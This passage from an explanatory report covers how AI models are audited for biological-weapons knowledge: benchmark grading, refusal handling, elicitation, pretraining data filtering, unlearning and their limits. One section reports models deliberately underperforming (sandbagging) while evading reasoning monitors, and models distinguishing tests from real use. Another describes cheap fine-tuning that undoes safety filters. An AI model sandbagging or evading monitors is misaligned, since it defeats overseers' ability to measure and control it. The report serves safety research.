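Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, and eight other models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The models did worse on tasks that called for tacit knowledge, such as an expert's sense of which approach is most likely to work. Sivakumar and colleagues chose difficult tasks and did not test human experts on them, so it is hard to say how good 59.2% is. The models could also search the internet, so the scores do not measure what they had learned in training.

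### Why fluent steps can mislead a grader

A weighted average can hide a fatal mistake. Suppose a rubric for the nut recipe has eight equally weighted criteria, and an answer meets all of them except taking off the lid. It scores 88%, but the glaze never turns crisp. How2Score would fail this answer because one critical failure is enough. Both results are useful in a safety audit, because the strict mark shows whether the steps would work as written and the average gives some idea of how much a skilled reader would have to fix.

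Rubrics can also miss unexpected mistakes. An answer might include every item on the rubric and then add a step that ruins the result. SecureBio partly deals with this in World Class Bio by listing things an answer must not contain, though experts can list only the errors they think of.

Graders also make mistakes. Sivakumar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models they tested, grade each criterion separately. They found no significant difference in scores between two graders. This suggests the grading is consistent, but two language models can agree because they overlook the same problem.

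*BioPRM* (2026) directly tests whether models can spot bad steps by asking them to find errors planted in biological protocols. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, judged 88.3% of individual steps correctly. The published rates imply that about 9% of the steps contained a planted error, so a grader that approved every step would have been right about 91% of the time. GPT-6 Luna found 56.6% of the faulty steps, and most of the steps it flagged were fine. When it judged whole protocols, it missed a quarter of the faulty ones and flagged 43% of the sound ones.

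A planted error may change only a temperature or a word in a step that otherwise reads like good laboratory writing, so a grader that relies on how protocols usually sound has little evidence of the error. A rubric should help because it directs the grader to particular details, but a rubric for a hazardous procedure would be as dangerous to share as the lists of essential steps mentioned earlier.

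### Finding the fault in a failed procedure

Someone whose experiment has failed needs a diagnosis more than another copy of the protocol. ProtocolQA, a section of the 2024 biology test set LAB-Bench, tests this kind of diagnosis. According to *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the question writers changed or removed a step in published protocols. The model reads the flawed version and a description of what went wrong, then chooses the correction from several options.

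OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model has to write the correction itself. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience also took this version. The median scientist scored 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. All the models in that comparison, including OpenAI's o3, scored below both. Those results date from August 2025 and are little evidence of how current models perform.

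*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) includes ProtocolQA2, a harder version of ProtocolQA with 125 tasks. It uses longer protocols, some of them unpublished, and sometimes gives the model the whole document as a PDF. Experts planted an error that would clearly spoil the result, such as a changed incubation temperature. The prompt asks for only one error because models tend to suggest several changes at once, and a model could otherwise get credit by listing every likely fault.

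Across the task types that the old and new suites share, accuracy was 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the new one. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to more realistic tasks and to models having to write answers instead of choosing them. So a high score on the original ProtocolQA may overstate how well a model would diagnose a real failure.

Other tests use the same idea. BioLP-bench puts a critical mistake into a protocol and has the model identify the step that caused the failure. BioProBench, which *K-Bench* (2026) describes as a large collection of protocols paired with a benchmark, covers error correction as well as protocol writing.

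The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to hazardous work. Its 322 questions cover practical virology, including problems a researcher would diagnose from an image. SecureBio chose methods with both harmless and harmful uses, and left out general laboratory skills and overtly hazardous material. To answer correctly, a model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five statements, for example, a random guess would be right about 3% of the time, because there are 31 ways to select at least one.

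The pre-release GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test. *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 57.4%. The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because different organisations ran the tests. The comparison with experts also needs some care, because SecureBio often gave them only a subset of the questions.

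These scores are strong evidence that models can give useful written advice on failed experiments, but the laboratory trial with 153 novices gives reason to doubt that beginners would benefit much from such advice.

Once models outscore specialists, these tests also provide much less reassurance. The digest reports that several Claude models scored 0.79 to 1.00 on longer virology tasks, so those tasks do little to distinguish between them. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as able to help synthesize known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones.

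### Carrying out steps with tools

A model with access to software can carry out part of a procedure in addition to describing it. In one task from SecureBio's ABC-Bench, the model writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. Two other tasks involve designing DNA on a computer. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert, but it sometimes lost marks for simple programming errors, such as wrong indentation. A tester who looked only at the score could mistake these errors for ignorance of biology.

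A big advantage of tests with tools is that a program can often check the result. Laurent and colleagues include 14 tasks in which a model designs a complete protocol for copying and joining DNA. Software then simulates the steps and checks whether they would produce the requested molecule, so fluent writing does not help a model pass. But a simulation cannot show whether a person would pipette the right amount or keep the samples free of contamination.

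### Separating refusal from inability

Sivakumar and colleagues give a model zero marks for refusing to answer, the same as if it lacked the knowledge. This makes sense for measuring how useful a model is to scientists, but in a hazard audit it can understate a model's capability.

If a model refuses a share $r$ of the questions and answers a share $a$ of the rest correctly, it scores $(1-r)a$ when refusals count as wrong. If it knew the answer to every question it refused, its true score would be $(1-r)a + r$, which is higher by $r$. SecureBio reports that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a test on dangerous human pathogens. If a model refused exactly 90% and got 70% of the rest right, its true score could be anywhere from 7% to 97%, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from the result.

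SecureBio also reports scores that exclude refused questions. This is better than counting them as wrong, but it assumes that the refused questions are about as hard as the others. A model may well refuse the most specialised questions, which would make these scores too high.

Refusals are also hard to classify. In tests with biological design software, the pre-release GPT-5.5 sometimes declined the task, offered a safer alternative, and then gave suggestions that met some of the original criteria. In one task it said it was refusing in every run but still earned points. So an auditor should grade what an answer contains, whether or not it opens with a refusal.

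The cleanest solution is to test a version that the developer has not trained to refuse. Outside auditors need the developer's help to do this. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April with the external content filter switched off, but the model still refused some questions because of its training.

### Why auditors train a model further

Elicitation is the effort an auditor makes to bring out what a model can do. Without it, a model may score far below its actual ability because of an unfamiliar question format, a poor prompt or refusal training.

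Further training can help distinguish between these explanations. If fine-tuning mostly draws on abilities that a model already has, as the research mentioned earlier suggests, a little more training can make a hidden ability visible again. This matters especially for open-weight models, which anyone can download and continue to train. An auditor who tests only the released version could miss what the model can do after someone changes it, which matters more than how it behaves at release.

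However, a model that improves after further training on thousands of virology papers may have learned the subject from them. A large improvement after brief training on unrelated material is better evidence that the model already had the knowledge. Auditors therefore need to record how much training they did and what data they used.

O'Brien and colleagues ran such a check by training their model on 98,764 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that contained words from their list of biological terms. Its score on the 868-question subset rose from 43.6% to 45.6%. A model whose training data they had filtered improved by about the same amount. Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests therefore explains little of the difference between the two models.

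Auditors can also elicit more from a model without training it, by allowing more attempts or more computing time. When Sivakumar and colleagues took the best of ten answers to each question, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 59.2% to about 75%. But they used the rubric to choose the best answer, and although an expert might recognise that answer without a rubric, a novice probably could not. OpenAI compares GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a specialised biology model, with GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing power to answer. It expects the Pro model to do better in some areas for which it did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5, including virology. A score is therefore incomplete unless it is reported with the number of attempts and the amount of computing power allowed.

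### Leaked questions and models that recognise a test

If test questions appear in the training data, a model can memorise the answers. Suppose a model knows half of the material and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It would get that fifth right and half of the rest, scoring 60% instead of 50%. WMDP has been public since 2024, so there has been plenty of time for its questions to enter the training data of recent models.

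A model with web search can look up the answers during the test instead of recalling them. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* describes virology tests with browsing in which certain websites were blocked, a classifier flagged possible cheating, and a person reviewed every flagged case.

Keeping the questions private is a stronger protection, but then outsiders cannot check their quality. If WMDP had been private, O'Brien and colleagues could not have found the problem with its longest answers. A reasonable compromise is to publish some examples and keep the rest secret, though even the examples might be too sensitive when the subject is a weapon.

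Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is. A model that recognises a test could cause the opposite error by performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model often distinguishes tests from real use, even when it does not say so.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, without alerting the systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, so this is evidence only that Astra can sandbag when instructed to. Still, an auditor can't rule out sandbagging just because the model's reasoning looks honest. Odd results, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones on the same subject, would be a reason to investigate.

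Developers' reports often omit information readers need to judge these problems. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several reports with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's o3 report fully or partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its ProtocolQA results.

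## Removing hazardous text before training

If a test shows that a model can state a hazardous procedure, its developer can train it to refuse, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away. With data filtering, the developer removes chosen documents or tokens from the corpus before training, so the model never learns from them. For the nut recipe, the developer would delete every page about glazed nuts, though the model might still work out the recipe from pages about butter, sugar and slow cookers.

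### One document in twelve

The Deep Ignorance project is the most detailed public test of this idea in a language model. O'Brien and colleagues tried to train models with little knowledge of biological weapons, and they used WMDP's biology questions as a proxy for that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers that WMDP's makers had collected on the same subjects as its questions. Llama 3.3 70B picked out about 6,000 terms typical of these papers, and a program flagged every document in the corpus that contained at least two of them. The researchers also trained a small classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples to separate documents on the target subject from ordinary biology and general text. Because the classifier read only the flagged documents, running it took about 0.83% of the computing power used to train a model.

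The classifier had less effect on the finished models than this design suggests. In the pretraining data, O'Brien and colleagues deleted every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier to check them. This removed 8.42% of more than 400 million documents, or more than 33 million. They tried two filters on the midtraining data. The strong one again deleted every flagged document (9.36% of the total), while the weak one deleted only those that the classifier also classified as hazardous (4.96%). The classifier would therefore have kept almost half of the flagged midtraining documents, so the word list probably removed a lot of harmless text from the pretraining data as well.

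They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered and unfiltered data had the same design and settings, so any large difference in knowledge between them should come from the data.

### Near-chance scores

The filtered models did no better than random guessing on the WMDP questions when the answer options were hidden. They also scored lower than the unfiltered model when the options were visible, though some safeguards added after training lowered these scores further.

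Even without filtering, the model scored only 36.3% with the options hidden, which corresponds to knowing about 15% of the answers and guessing the rest. O'Brien and colleagues had stopped training once the model passed 50% on the public version of the test, to save computing power for the filtering experiments. Filtering thus kept a small model from learning a modest amount. A much larger model might learn more from the few relevant pages that a filter misses.

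The filter was also unusually well matched to the test because its terms came from the same body of papers as the questions. A developer filtering for another hazard would rarely have such a collection.

O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss outside the target subject when they tested reading comprehension, physical common sense, school and college biology, and knowledge of 53 subjects. In their shorter summary, however, they report that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on the MMLU knowledge test, while the weak filter caused no notable damage.

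### Retraining on the removed subject

The main attraction of filtering is that it should be hard to undo. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues simulated an attack by fine-tuning their models on two passes through the 24,453 papers, or about 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens. They call a model tamper-resistant if it still scores below the unfiltered model after such an attack. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

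Models with safeguards added after training did much worse, because a small amount of fine-tuning on the papers brought their scores back up to the unfiltered model's. Fine-tuning on largely unrelated Wikipedia articles also broke these safeguards, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that the safeguards had only hidden the knowledge, while filtering had kept the models from learning it.

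Even so, 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run costs about $50, and that someone with suitable data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100. The second figure may be too low, since the filtered models were still behind at the end of the run, but an attacker who can afford 10,000 steps can probably afford 50,000.

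O'Brien and colleagues accept this but argue that data will be harder to get than computing power, since even WMDP's proxy material was expensive to make and truly hazardous material should be harder to assemble. This defence is reasonable where expert knowledge is scarce, but weak where a few hundred public papers would be enough. O'Brien, the project's lead author, has also written that filtering alone does not make open-weight models safe, and that he worries companies treat it as if it does.

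### Supplying the text, and supplying false text

A filtered model can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstract, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt.

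The result matters because many assistants can now search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right page could read it directly, so a model that repeats the page adds little. Their argument holds for questions whose answer is in the abstract. A model that combines several pages, or uses them to explain why an experiment failed, could add much more. These questions did not test that ability.

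O'Brien and colleagues also tried to mislead the models, expecting this to make them harder to retrain. They had Claude rewrite the 24,453 papers in two false versions and mixed these into the midtraining data. One version had errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other drastically changed the text and filled it with school-level cell biology. The false papers slowed retraining slightly at best, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the WMDP questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field's vocabulary to guess better. They also suspect that the errors did not add up to any consistent false belief because Claude rewrote each paper separately.

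### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers used a classifier to find harmful text, removed it, and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and the models kept their useful abilities.

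Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction relative to chance. Random guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8 points above, and the 2.9-point difference is a third of 8.7. Under the guessing formula from the previous section, the unfiltered model answered about 12% of the questions without guessing, and the filtered model about 8%. The effect is real but small, and both models scored too low to be much use to anyone. The filtered Deep Ignorance models came closer to chance, but the two projects used different tests, filters and models, so comparing their results shows little about which filter was better.

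### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents can remove harmless text along with the hazardous text. Suppose a page of nut recipes ends with a paragraph on treating allergic reactions, and a developer wants to remove medicine from the corpus. A document filter must either delete the whole page, including the recipes, or keep the medical paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove only the medical tokens. They chose medicine because it is a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge and has plenty of test questions. They wanted to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject.

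No existing corpus had a label on every token, so the researchers had to make one. They labelled the tokens using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns, many of which respond to one kind of content.

1. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each pattern in Google's Gemma 2 9B responds to, and Claude Sonnet 4 selected the medical ones. After Rathi and Radford dropped unreliable descriptions, 600 patterns remained.
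2. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these patterns very strongly.
3. A token next to a medical one also counted if it activated at least one medical pattern. They repeated this step until no more tokens qualified.

The third step labels whole phrases. In "insert the catheter", for example, all three words should get the label because the whole instruction is medical.

Running Gemma over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It combines two language models that process the text in opposite directions, so it can use the words on both sides of "virus", for example, to tell whether a passage is about disease or computer security.

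The researchers tried two ways of using the classifier's labels. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the training program leaves the model's predictions of them out of the loss. With removal, the program also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which keeps the token out of the input but leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how far filtering set them back. Let $L_0(C)$ be the loss on medical text of an unfiltered model trained with computing power $C$. If a filtered model trained with the same $C$ has a loss of $\ell$, then

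$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{L_0^{-1}(\ell)}$$

where the denominator is the computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A slowdown of 30 means that an unfiltered model could match the filtered one with a thirtieth of the computing power. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. It grew with model size for both methods.

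The 7,000 figure is probably much less certain than the 30. Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so training compute should grow with roughly the square of the number of parameters. By that rule, their largest model used about 900 times as much compute as their smallest. A 7,000-fold slowdown would put the matching unfiltered model below the smallest one they trained, so they would have to extrapolate beyond their data.

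Masking directly changes the loss on medical text, so Rathi and Radford also tested the models with questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored around chance. In written answers to common health questions, graded by Claude Sonnet 4, token filtering made a correct answer about ten times less likely. One model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology but did not noticeably reduce their knowledge of other subjects.

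This precision depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing more text and training a larger model, but the model then learned everything else somewhat less well.

### Restoring a removed subject for under $80

The best evidence on how hard it is to fully undo a filter comes from protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. These models don't write instructions, so they offer no direct evidence about procedures, but they allow a clean test of how long a filter's effects last.

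Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had little effect on their predictions of other proteins. As with Rathi and Radford's models, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Removing more data had diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but worsened predictions of viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much.

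They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed. At every size, the models matched their unfiltered counterparts within 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the original training. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single Nvidia H100 processor. They put the cost of that run at $47 to $79. Smaller models cost less to restore, so a very large one might cost much more.

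The filtered Deep Ignorance models did not recover fully after a training run that cost about the same. This is probably partly because Maiwald and colleagues retrained their models on the data they had withheld, while O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 papers to make up for tens of millions of missing documents. Retraining on the withheld data is a realistic attack on protein models because public databases hold most of the relevant sequences. A filter on written procedures would last longer than the protein filter if the removed pages were hard to find, but not if anyone could download them again. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data.

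### Unlearning, routing and marking

A developer who filters training data and later changes the definition of hazardous text has to train the model again from scratch. Unlearning avoids this by changing a model that is already trained. One method, RMU, fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces meaningless internal activity while other text produces much the same activity as before. Circuit Breaking instead pushes the activity that hazardous text produces in an unrelated direction.

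Both take little compute to apply and relatively little to undo. When Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical text, the RMU model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as the token-removal model to catch up with the unfiltered model. It needed only a third fewer tokens than the document-filtered model, so RMU's disadvantage depends heavily on the kind of filter.

Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text supplied in its prompt, but unlearning can. Circuit Breaking, an unlearning method, stopped O'Brien and colleagues' models from using abstracts in the prompt, and combining it with filtering resisted more kinds of attack than either alone. But an attacker who both fine-tuned a model and supplied the text in the prompt defeated every combination of defenses the researchers tried.

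Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the hazardous text in the corpus but controls where the model stores what it learns from it. When the model trains on a flagged passage, the training program blocks updates to most of the parameters, so the new knowledge is stored in a small, chosen group. The developer can delete that group before release and keep a full version for trusted users. In principle the method can work even if some hazardous passages are not flagged, because a model that has started to store knowledge of a subject in that group may also store what it learns from unflagged passages there.

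Anthropic is studying GRAM, another method meant to give developers this kind of control over access. Anthropic has not used GRAM on any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its leading models. Its tests so far have measured only how well the models predict text.

Marking goes further and teaches the model the hazardous answers. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, call their version Token Inoculation. They continued training finished models on biology papers, with a special token before each sentence that a scoring program rated as hazardous. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous questions whose answers follow the special token, and on refusals to 500 of the same questions without it. The company serving the model never supplies the token, so the model should refuse. When users typed the token themselves, the model refused slightly more often.

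The table gives results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The last column comes from a separate test in which the models wrote their own answers. It shows how many of those answers at least one of three AI judges found to contain hazardous detail.

| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly (%) | General and biology questions answered correctly (%) | Answers with hazardous detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
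| Original model | 79.2 | 79.7 | 45.0 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9 | 47.9 | 3.5 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 | 13.8 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 | 6.9 |

Ordinary refusal training suppressed the most hazardous answers but also made the model refuse many harmless questions. Token Inoculation preserved far more of the model's usefulness, though in the written test the model still refused 30% of questions from a standard virology exam.

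Lee and colleagues did not compare their method with data filtering, so their results do not show which is better. Unlike filtering, marking works only while the developer keeps control of the model, because the hazardous knowledge remains in the parameters and anyone who obtained them could use it. The low scores in the table therefore reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge.

### What legitimate users lose

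A filter that removes the literature on dangerous viruses also removes it for people who develop vaccines. O'Brien and colleagues measured no loss when they tested whether harmless biology had survived, but they left out the exam questions on virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the material they had removed. Although this was a sensible way to check for unintended damage, the tests skipped the fields where legitimate users would lose most.

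Developers can still give selected people access to the removed knowledge. A filtered model can use documents in its prompt, so a company could connect it to a database of virology papers for approved researchers only. Rathi and Radford suggest training a separate version on the removed text for trusted users, which should cost much less than training a new model from scratch. Both arrangements require the company to control access to the model, so neither helps a scientist who has access only to a filtered open-weight model.

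Better filters would reduce the loss but might not eliminate it. Anthropic warns that some capabilities with both good and harmful uses may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. The steps that a vaccine protocol shares with the production of a dangerous virus are an obvious candidate.

### Does a model need to know what to refuse?

Two 2025 studies, one by Maini and colleagues and one by a team led by Kenneth Li, found that removing toxic text from training data can make a model harder to make safe. After safety training, models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick than models that had seen the toxic text. Both teams suggested that a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

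O'Brien and colleagues reply that filtering affects toxicity and technical knowledge differently. A model can insult someone using ordinary words that appear in many harmless pages, so no filter can remove that ability. Knowledge of a specialised laboratory method has to be exact and comes from a small number of pages. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it fits the evidence so far, but nobody has tested it by filtering the same corpus for both kinds of text.

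Rathi and Radford tested this objection more directly by training their filtered models to refuse health questions. The token-removal model refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing ordinary requests any more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The objection therefore has some merit for document filters, even when the target is knowledge.

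The successful refusals may also rely on a crude distinction. Rathi and Radford think the model learns to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Their filtered models could separate medicine from other subjects but had trouble distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious diseases. A developer who wants a model to explain how a vaccine works but refuse to help make a virus needs it to make that kind of distinction.

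Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that hazardous knowledge helps a model refuse hazardous questions without refusing harmless ones. They varied the share of correct answers in the hazardous part of their training data from 30% to 100%, and models that kept more hazardous knowledge did better. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.54 over 24 runs with a single model. This result supports keeping the knowledge in a model that a company controls, but not in one that anyone can download and retrain.

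### Filters as a tool for censors

Software that removes knowledge of weapons from a model could just as easily remove knowledge of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that safety researchers are building tools that governments and companies can use for censorship. They cite a *Financial Times* report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords, which is close to the first stage of O'Brien and colleagues' filter. Censorship can also spread without any filter. Western models withhold some information when users write in simplified Chinese, apparently because censors have already screened so much of the available Chinese text.

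Ball and Hackemann describe filtering before training as the censor's most demanding option and the one with the deepest effect. It requires control of the whole training process and a great deal of computing power, so only a large company or a state can do it, while anyone who runs a chatbot can change its instructions in minutes. Ball and Hackemann do not want safety research to stop, because the harms it prevents are real. They call for more openness about training, independent audits, and enough competition that users can choose another model. They also consider the objection that a determined government has simpler methods, such as banning foreign models.

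Users are less likely to notice that text was removed before training than to notice a ban or a refusal. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that an answer exists. A model that has never read about an event will probably give a vague or wrong answer, and the user may not suspect that anyone removed anything. The gap is easier to repair than to notice, because a user who finds the missing text can paste it into the prompt, as an attacker could.

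Secrecy makes the problem worse. When O'Brien and colleagues published their work in 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data for safety, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or what effect it had. A developer could publish the categories it filters and the share of documents it removes from each without helping an attacker. Publishing the removed pages could help one, and O'Brien and colleagues withheld theirs even though the subject was only a proxy. An outside auditor with confidential access could read a sample of the pages and check whether a filter for weapons had also removed pages about politics.

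### Subjects, not procedures

None of these filters selects text for containing procedures. O'Brien and colleagues' word list flags a page with two terms from a specialised vocabulary, whether the page is a laboratory protocol, a news report or a history of arms control. It misses usable steps written in everyday words. Rathi and Radford's classifier labels some instructions, such as the one about the catheter, but only because they are medical.

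Rathi and Radford acknowledge that a developer wants to remove the text that gives a model a dangerous capability, but a classifier finds text that contains knowledge of the subject. Some influential text may look harmless. The slope study found that models drew on pages of general code and mathematics when they calculated, and a filter aimed at one kind of calculation would remove few of those pages.

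The tests have the same limitation. WMDP and the medical exams mostly test knowledge of facts, and the other main measure is how well a model predicts text. The health questions required written answers, but nobody checked whether a reader could follow them as instructions. Lee and colleagues came closest to checking this, because their judges looked for procedures, conditions, quantities and materials. But the judges could flag a wrong answer, and more than 90% of RMU's answers to the hazardous questions were incorrect, so some of the flagged detail may have been useless.

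If models learn the outline of a procedure from many pages and its settings from a few, as suggested earlier, a subject filter should remove the settings and leave much of the outline. For the glazed nuts, the model could still say to coat, heat and cool them, but its times would be unreliable. That would help safety, since a missing or wrong setting is often a critical failure. But the protection would be fragile, because a user who found one page with the right settings could supply them in the prompt.

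Researchers could test this with a harmless craft such as glass-blowing. They would remove every page on the craft, train one model on the remaining text and another on the full corpus, and have both write procedures and answer factual questions. Glass-blowers could check the procedures for critical failures. If the filtered model failed the factual questions but still wrote workable steps, the near-chance scores on WMDP would be much less reassuring.

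Token filtering could also hide only the operational detail in a hazardous procedure and leave the surrounding science. The model would then be more useful to a vaccine researcher, and it might still learn enough about the subject to recognise a request it should refuse. But the classifier would have to recognise which temperatures and quantities matter, and the model could learn the hidden details from a single page that the classifier missed.

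## Why a clean audit does not prove absence

Suppose an auditor searches a model's training data for a hazardous procedure, tests the model as well, and finds nothing. The natural conclusion is that the model cannot supply the procedure. That conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The search would have found every document that contains the procedure.
2. No combination of the other documents teaches it.
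3. The tests drew out the best the model can do.
4. Nothing that a user adds, such as a web search, a file or a tool, supplies what is missing.

If the first two premises were certain, the auditor would not need the third, because a model cannot learn what its training text does not teach. The auditor could likewise ignore the first two if the third were certain, because the tests would reveal anything the model had learned. All three are doubtful in practice, so searching the corpus and testing the model makes a better case than doing either alone, but the auditor needs the fourth premise in every case.

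### Pages outside the search

The index of Apertus's training data covers only about 57% of the tokens. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues, who built it, write that guaranteeing safety requires covering the full dataset. If hazardous pages are spread evenly, a procedure that appears on one page has a 43% chance of being outside the index. With five copies on unrelated sites, the chance that all of them are outside is 0.43⁵, or about 1.5%. The search is therefore least reliable for rare procedures, which are often the ones that matter most. It also misses some pages inside the index, for instance because they are in another language.

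Labels for whole pages can also miss a few usable steps inside a long document, and Rathi and Radford conclude from their filtering experiments that models can learn effectively from such short passages.

### Facts that no document states

The second premise is harder to check, because a model might work out something that no page contains. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested this with geography in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave five real cities made-up names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction from that city to a known one at least 2,000 kilometres away. One distance only places a city somewhere on a large circle, but several together fix its position.

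When the researchers asked which city a name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to answer other questions. Asked what people eat in the unnamed city, it gave the correct food a 57% probability when the other options came from neighbouring countries.

Other tasks required the models to pool more evidence. In one, each model trained on single flips of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were not very accurate when asked about the coin, but the probabilities they gave identified the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

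Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training statements in the prompt instead of training on them. GPT-3.5 then failed at the city and coin tasks. An auditor therefore can't find out what a set of documents would teach a model just by showing it the documents, at least if the model is of that generation and has to answer without written reasoning.

Models also pick up general behaviour from narrow evidence. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot speaks German. When they prompted the model as that chatbot, it answered in German. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites another experiment, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave in general as if it were living in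 that century. These results make it harder to predict what a corpus will teach, but adopting a manner is very different from deducing a specific detail such as a temperature.

### From one hidden city to a long procedure

Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 probably could not make such inferences where safety is at stake, because the inferences would have to be far more complex. The training sets in their experiments also made inference unusually easy, with thousands of consistent statements about each hidden fact. The web might hold only a handful of hints about a laboratory setting, mixed with irrelevant and mistaken text. However, GPT-4 made these inferences better than GPT-3.5 did, and both models are now old.

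A procedure would also require several inferences to be right at once. Suppose five settings are missing from the corpus and a model infers each one correctly 56% of the time, as it did with the cities. If the inferences are independent, it gets all five right about 5.5% of the time. This is only an illustration, but it shows how quickly the success rate falls when a procedure depends on several inferred facts. The chance still isn't zero, and someone able to test the results could keep trying.

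More recent experiments have tested whether models can combine facts they already know, which is a simpler skill. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) asked questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?", which requires two facts, after checking that each model knew every fact involved. Three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, still answered only 37% to 64% of the two-fact questions correctly, and at most 12% of those requiring four or more facts.

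Experiments on small models suggest one reason. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial facts. It learned to combine two facts if the second had been part of another combination during training. If the second fact had only appeared alone, the model knew it but could not use it as the second fact in a combination, apparently because the model's upper layers had learned to output an answer the lower layers had already found and could not look up a second fact themselves.

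*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) reports a similar failure when the fact linking the two halves of a question does not appear in any two-step training example. The paper introduces a new kind of model that can pass this test if it trains only on the answers. When it trained on every token, as language models do, its accuracy rose and then fell.

If models trained on the web behave the same way, a rare hazardous detail would be especially hard to use, because few documents would combine it with anything else. That is somewhat reassuring for an auditor, but relying on it would be risky.

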